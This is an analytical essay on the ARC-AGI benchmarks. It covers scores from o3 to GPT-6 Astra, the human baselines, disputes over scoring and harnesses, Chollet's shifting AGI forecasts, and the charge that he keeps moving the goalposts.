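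Their criticism of the benchmark is stronger than their criticism of o3. The latter relied on Chollet's guess that o3 explored an enormous number of paths, but it is hard to call the six-attempt run massive trial and error unless each attempt involved a lot of it. Chollet could also reply that combining known operations in a new way is what he means by fluid intelligence. But he could not easily dismiss their point that real problems seldom come in a form as convenient as the benchmark's tasks.

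Mitchell had raised a more testable doubt in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* She asked whether o3 had found the general ideas behind the puzzles or narrower patterns that happened to work. She recalled a DeepMind network that played the video game *Breakout* very well until researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. The network had apparently learned which action to take for which pixels without learning the general concept of a paddle or a ball.

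Her group then examined the rules that models use. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested the released o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside". The models had to give both an answer and the rule behind it. The team then judged by hand whether each rule captured the intended idea, merely fitted the demonstrations or was wrong.

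o3 got 77.1% of the answers right at medium effort when the grids were written as numbers, compared with 73% for people who saw pictures. But in a similar run where o3 could also use Python, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude instead listed the rarest colours by their code numbers and picked the second, which happened to give the right answer.

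The gap between o3 and people is less certain than those percentages suggest. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave alongside correct answers, and they did not test whether people who saw only numbers would take similar shortcuts. o3 also gave an intended rule in at least one of its text runs on 86% of the puzzles, though its score overstated how reliably it found such rules.

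o3 had the opposite problem when it was given images and could use Python. It gave an intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but a correct grid for only 29.2%. This fits Mikel Bober-Irizar's argument in his newsletter, anokas, that models struggle to read and write grids, especially large ones. A model receives a grid one row at a time, so two neighbouring cells in a column may be 60 tokens apart. In his earlier work, models scored up to twice as high when they could try each puzzle both by rows and by columns. Scores can therefore understate what a model has understood, as well as overstate it when the model uses a shortcut.

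Mitchell's group also replaced the ten digits that stand for colours with symbols such as "!" and "&", leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, scored 77.2% and 80.8% in two runs on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks with digits, but 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols, a drop of about 14 points. Beger and colleagues suspected that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the usual digits. Models may also just handle digits better than strings of punctuation. Either way, GPT-5.2 still solved nearly two-thirds of the puzzles with symbols, so familiarity with the format explains only part of its success.

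In November 2026, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each for *ConceptARC at Scale* and compared how several open-weight models represented them internally. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, clustered together even when their rules and layouts differed. This looks like the reusable functions in Chollet's theory. The clusters matched the broader ideas behind the puzzles, such as "inside and outside", much less closely.

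The same models applied their rules unreliably. The most accurate one got 63% of the test grids right on average, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If errors fell at random, a model with a 63% success rate would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles. The models had probably found a dependable rule for some puzzles and a partial or fragile one for many others.

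### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. Chollet and colleagues had started work on it in late 2021, so it was not originally a response to o3. They kept the coloured grids and the two attempts per test, but tried to remove the weaknesses of the first version. ARC Prize excluded every task that entrants in the 2020 competition had solved, mostly by brute-force search. With the first version, the organisers had also reused 100 private tasks in four competitions and released about 10,000 scores on them, which gave entrants a way to tune their programs to those tasks.

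The new puzzles combine more rules. In one, the solver crops the picture to a frame, resizes the coloured shapes and fits each into a hole of the same shape. In another, the solver stacks shapes on the left or the right depending on the colour of their outline. Some puzzles define their own symbols, such as a rectangle that shows which colour to give any shape with the same number of holes. ARC Prize found that reasoning models could reliably discover one or two general rules but struggled when rules interacted or depended on context.

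ARC Prize said that ARC-AGI-2 was still about as easy for people, relative to AI, as ARC-AGI-1. But Chollet and colleagues found that people needed an average of 2.7 minutes per ARC-AGI-2 task, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts the average at about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

To measure human performance, ARC Prize recruited 407 members of the public for supervised tests in San Diego. They earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. About nine or ten people tried each task, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*. A task qualified only if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts.

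ARC Prize's announcement reported scores of 100% for a "human panel" and 60% for the average participant. The panel scored 100% because ARC Prize discarded tasks that fewer than two people had solved. The score shows that every remaining task is possible for some people, not that any one person could solve them all. The 60% is a better guide to ordinary performance, although *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the participants were not a representative sample of the population.

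The first AI scores on the new semi-private tasks were very low:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 64.2% | 60% |
| o3-preview, smaller run | 75.7% | about 4% (estimate) |
| Released o3, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% |
| Released o3, low effort | 41% | 1.9% |
| Winner of the 2020 Kaggle competition | 17% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.3% | 0% |

Chollet and colleagues treated scores below 5% as noise, so the released o3 had not clearly beaten a brute-force program from 2020. At medium effort, o3 cost $2.52 a task, far less than the roughly $17 ARC Prize had paid people. At high effort, it answered only 15 of the 120 tasks and got 6% of those right. ARC Prize left that run off its leaderboard because o3 tended to answer the easier tasks first.

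These results show that o3's ability to combine rules broke down quickly as the puzzles became more complex. It is unclear from the results how much of the failure was due to poor reasoning, because ARC-AGI-2 also has larger grids with more objects, and grid size alone can cause a model to fail.

### How the two forecasts fared

In December, Chollet had said that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even at high compute. The released o3 scored 2.9%, but this is weak evidence for his forecast because it was a different model from o3-preview and used less compute. ARC Prize made a closer comparison in March, using puzzles carried over from the first benchmark to estimate that o3-preview would score about 4% in the smaller configuration and perhaps 15 to 20% in the larger, at thousands of dollars per task. Both estimates are well below 30%, as Chollet had forecast, but nobody ran o3-preview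 on the full benchmark. Chollet was also predicting the difficulty of a test he was still helping to design, and ARC Prize had studied where reasoning models failed when it wrote the new tasks.

The study of human performance did not settle Chollet's other forecast, that a smart person would score over 95% without training. The average participant in San Diego tried only about 33 test grids, too few to show how a strong solver would do on a full set of 120 tasks. Chollet may have expected ARC-AGI-2 to be as easy for able solvers as ARC-AGI-1, since two people had scored 97% and 98% on the earlier benchmark's private tasks. On the tasks kept after selection, Chollet and colleagues reported that people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. This average reveals little about how smart people would do, but it is relevant to Chollet's own criterion for AGI, which uses "regular humans" as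 the standard. They failed about a third of the time on puzzles that ARC Prize described as easy for them.

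## New benchmarks, rising scores and shorter forecasts, mid-2025 to December 2026

In August 2025 Chollet told Patel that he had cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to five because of test-time adaptation. He had long argued that a model that stays fixed after training cannot handle a truly new problem, and developers now had several ways to let a model adjust while working on one.

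Chollet remained unconvinced that the AI companies had the right design. In a mid-2025 talk, covered in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path*, he described Ndea's version of the guided program search he had proposed in 2024. It would draw on a library of reusable abstractions, and each solved problem could add to the library.

### ARC-AGI-2 from 3% to 96%

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from almost nothing to nearly perfect in about 19 months. The December 2025 figures in this table come from ARC Prize (2025) and the 2026 figures from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores that leaves out costs:

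| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Released o3, medium effort | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's added software | 54% | about $30 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | not given |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | not given |

Opus 4.5 scored 13 times as high as o3 at a slightly lower cost, so the early gains did not come simply from spending more on computing. By June 2026 the best model scored far above the 60% that ARC Prize had reported for its average human participant.

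Entrants to the 2025 Kaggle competition, whose systems had to run offline and at low cost, did much worse. The winning team scored 24% on the fully private tasks, at $0.20 a task, and nobody claimed the grand prize, which required 85%. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) judged that engineering could close the remaining accuracy gap, but that closing the efficiency gap would take new scientific ideas.

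### Refinement loops and what a model already knows

Chollet and colleagues described 2025 as the year of the "refinement loop", in which a system writes a candidate program, checks it against a puzzle's demonstrations and uses the errors to improve it until it reproduces every demonstration. One competitor, Jeremy Berman, evolved programs written as plain-language instructions. Another, E. Pang, used Python and had the system build a library of useful functions as it went. The start-up Poetiq ran Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement loop, which raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 a task.

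Chollet and colleagues thought commercial models did something similar inside a chain of thought. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think, a slower version, used 138,000. A longer chain lets a model check its work and try again, though this puzzle evidently did not require one.

They also counted retraining a network on a single puzzle as refinement. By that definition, almost any method that tries, checks and tries again is refinement, so the category explains little. One of their examples counts against Chollet's earlier claim that gradient descent needs enormous amounts of data. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Andrew Gu, starts with an untrained network of 76,000 parameters and fits it to one puzzle by gradient descent, with no other data and no search through alternatives. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks but only about 4% of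 ARC-AGI-2.

Chollet and colleagues were less impressed by the range of tasks the reasoning models could handle. They held that AI could reliably automate a kind of task only if the model's training data covered the subject well and its answers could be checked. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions. They wrote that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. The contrast seems overstated, because doctors and chess players also reason much better in their own fields. But people cope with the puzzles after far less preparation than any model gets.

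Chollet and colleagues quoted Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning on an ARC task as evidence that knowledge of the puzzles was helping. The model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code, although ARC Prize's prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. They admitted they could not say how much this familiarity added to scores.

A company could prepare much more thoroughly by having a model generate its own training puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a procedure in which a model invents puzzles, solves them, keeps the solutions that pass a check and trains on the reasoning behind them. After millions of rounds, few private tasks would be truly unfamiliar to the model. Chollet told Fast Company that he believed OpenAI had spent "tens of millions" on this kind of training in 2025, according to an extract that funkervogt posted in *Artificial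 General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. He called it "preemptive brute forcing" and expected it to happen again with his next benchmark.

He may be right, but Gemini's colour codes show only that it had seen ARC puzzles, which had been online since 2019. Mitchell's group replaced the digits with symbols, and that test limits how much the format alone can explain, but not how much a model gains from practising similar rules.

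### A benchmark made of games

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, replacing the format of fixed examples with 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. ARC Prize tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but does not explain how.

The player therefore has to discover what the controls do, work out what counts as winning and plan how to win. In the game cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player must realise that the aim is to recreate a pattern in the top-left corner, and that the container's position determines where the paint goes. Later levels add mechanics and combine them with earlier ones. To make the games harder to rehearse, ARC Prize kept 110 of them private and made those different from the 25 public ones.

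Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. For each level, the human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An agent no faster than that baseline scores

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

An agent that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, their weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If an agent matches people on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the next two and never finishes the fourth, its score for the game is

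(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%

Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can think for any length of time between moves, but ARC Prize stops it once it has used five times the human move count for a level.

When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40% and GPT-5.4 at 0.20%. An agent that completed only the easy first level of every five-level game, at human pace, would have scored about 7%, so the models were failing almost from the start of the games.

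GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did no better that spring, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 found the rotating key by its fourth move and the paint by its sixth, but it never combined them. Both models often mistook a game for one they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout. In another game, Opus won the first level while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character, then kept that belief and got stuck on the second. These failures look very much like Chollet's old description of a model that retrieves a familiar template and applies it where it does not fit.

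### Fairness and the harness

Critics objected that ARC Prize had designed the scoring to produce low numbers. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reported complaints about the squared penalty and the treatment of AI systems that beat the human baseline. Others objected that ARC Prize had barred custom harnesses from its official leaderboard. A harness is the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and available actions. Chollet replied that today's models do well only when people build elaborate scaffolding around them, and that the scaffolding contains the human intelligence.

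ARC Prize had some evidence for this. In a version of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% unaided and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke. In a second game, which the researchers had not seen when they built the harness, the model scored 0% with or without it. The first result shows that Opus could read the grid well enough to play, so poor perception does not explain its unaided score of 0% in that game. The second suggests that the harness supplied a strategy for particular kinds of game. Neither result shows how a model would perform with a harness that only improved its memory.

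That became the main dispute when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores on the 55 semi-private games under two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

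| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

OpenAI advertised the 99.9% score. Many outlets compared it with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, but Sol had used the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that with the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still an eightfold increase in two months. Sol's score with the other harness is only an estimate. OpenAI thought it would have been around 30%, according to a passage quoted by the user intenex on the forum Hacker News.

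Memory seems to account for most of the difference between the columns. Under the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with reasoning off as with reasoning at low effort. This may be because a model that cannot reason in private writes more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness keeps, but ARC Prize did not test this.

Chollet's complaint about scaffolding does not apply well to the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategies for the games. TNW noted that any developer can use the same features. The adapter arguably gives the fairer comparison with people, because those in ARC Prize's testing centre could also remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize still says that a future AGI should succeed under the standard conditions, but it now reports results from both setups.

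By 17 November, ARC Prize's results list showed GPT-6.2 at 100%. The list does not include the harness used for each score, so this figure does not show how much GPT-6.2 improved on Astra.

### A failed hypothesis about efficiency

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because it thought even a model that solved a game would need much more trial and error. In September it reported that it had been wrong. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now described success as closer to all or nothing, saying that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

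The human baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level, so Astra beat successful players, who are harder to beat than the average participant. But the benchmark measures only the experience a player gains inside the game. Chollet's 2019 formula also counts a system's priors and relevant training experience against it. OpenAI has not said whether it trained Astra on thousands of similar games. If it did, Astra would score much lower by that formula than its move counts suggest.

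Astra was also expensive. Its 99.9% run cost about $342 a game. ARC Prize had paid people about $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each one they completed, so Astra cost roughly 19 times as much as a person who completed a game.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not call Astra AGI. It pointed out that the games, unlike most of the real world, have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

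### Astra's symbolic notes

Astra's notes during games drew almost as much attention as its scores. In one game it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to mechanisms it had named after their colours. Elsewhere it listed each control's coordinates and function. ARC Prize had seen other models keep such notes, but less precisely and compactly.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of pure deep learning, had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product now built and used such models. He added that nobody outside the company knew how the system worked or how robust the ability was, and he expected plenty of failures on open-ended tasks.

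The notes support the idea, which Chollet shares, that solving a new problem involves building something like an explicit program. They are weaker evidence for a hybrid design, because a language model can learn to write algebra the same way it learns to write English, and nothing in the notes shows a separate symbolic component.

Astra came closer to Chollet's proposal in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, then checked the predictions against what happened. On longer runs it built small software libraries for a single game. But Astra itself apparently controlled when programs were written and run, whereas Ndea had set out to build a search system around the network. ARC Prize also warned that its human players had no such tools.

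### The forecasts of 2026

In February 2026, a month before ARC-AGI-3 launched, Chollet wrote that he expected models to saturate it in "about one year". He added that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted it directly. In March he forecast AGI for around 2030 or the early 2030s, roughly in line with the five-year estimate he had given Patel.

After Astra's results, Chollet wrote in a post quoted in the Hacker News discussion that progress had been "about 2x faster than I anticipated". He thought its speed would surprise many people and upset views they had formed by using older models. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), which summarised a report by The Decoder, said he had also brought forward his AGI forecast, but the article gave no new date.

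Whether Chollet's verdict on his own forecast is right depends on the harness. Astra nearly solved the benchmark within six months, but only with its reasoning preserved. Under the standard harness it was still at 62.7%, and the year he had forecast would have ended in early 2027. Some readers of the thread thought six months instead of twelve was too small an error to matter. That is fair for a forecast about one benchmark, and it would be rash to halve the remaining time to AGI because of it. But Chollet had now moved his AGI estimate earlier twice in about a year, both times after models did better than he had expected.

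### Whether he moves the target

Critics say Chollet presents a benchmark as a test of general intelligence, then calls it too easy and publishes another once a model passes it. They compare this with how people once treated chess as proof of intelligence, then Go, then video games.

Chollet's early claims for the ARC puzzles were ambitious. In his 2019 paper, he wrote that they could measure a human-like form of general fluid intelligence and allow fair comparisons between people and machines. He suggested that a program able to solve them at human level could learn a wide range of other tasks from a few demonstrations. When the prize launched in June 2024, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that ARC was "a kind of IQ test for machine intelligence". Chollet and colleagues explain that they added "AGI" to "ARC" to distinguish it from other benchmarks, but the name also invites people to treat passing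 the test as achieving AGI.

ARC Prize answers that its benchmarks measure the remaining gap between AI and people, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls "definitionally a moving target". On this view, replacing a solved test is not suspicious, because the test can no longer measure that gap.

The dates partly support this answer, and the charge mostly fails for the second and third benchmarks. Chollet began work on ARC-AGI-2 in 2021, long before any model came close to solving the first version. ARC Prize said that solving ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, and it said so before any model had come close to solving it. The 2019 paper also listed weaknesses in the puzzles and described plans to improve them.

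It has more force against the first. An IQ test is supposed to show how intelligent someone is, yet in January 2025 Chollet said that passing ARC-AGI-1 revealed little about a system's intelligence, and he said so only after o3-preview had passed. The 2019 suggestion was also too strong, since o3-preview did well on the puzzles but, by ARC Prize's estimate, would have done badly on their successor. Chollet was right to lower his opinion of the test, but he had changed his mind and presented his new view as something people had failed to appreciate.

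By Chollet's criterion, AGI arrives when nobody can create new tasks that are "easy for regular humans" but hard for AI. Replacing the benchmark each time can therefore still be informative if replacements become harder to create. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before a model scored above 85%, ARC-AGI-2 lasted at most 15 months, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted under six months with the Provider Adapter. Meanwhile, the tasks have become harder for people. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles took people several times as long as those in the first set. A game in ARC-AGI-3 can take 20 minutes and qualifies if two people in ten finish it, which already stretches the meaning of "easy for regular humans".

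ARC Prize is now considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own abilities, and open-ended innovation. Few members of the public could demonstrate either in a 90-minute session. If the next benchmark measures those abilities, it may be a useful test of AI, but it will no longer measure the gap between ordinary people and AI that Chollet used to define AGI.
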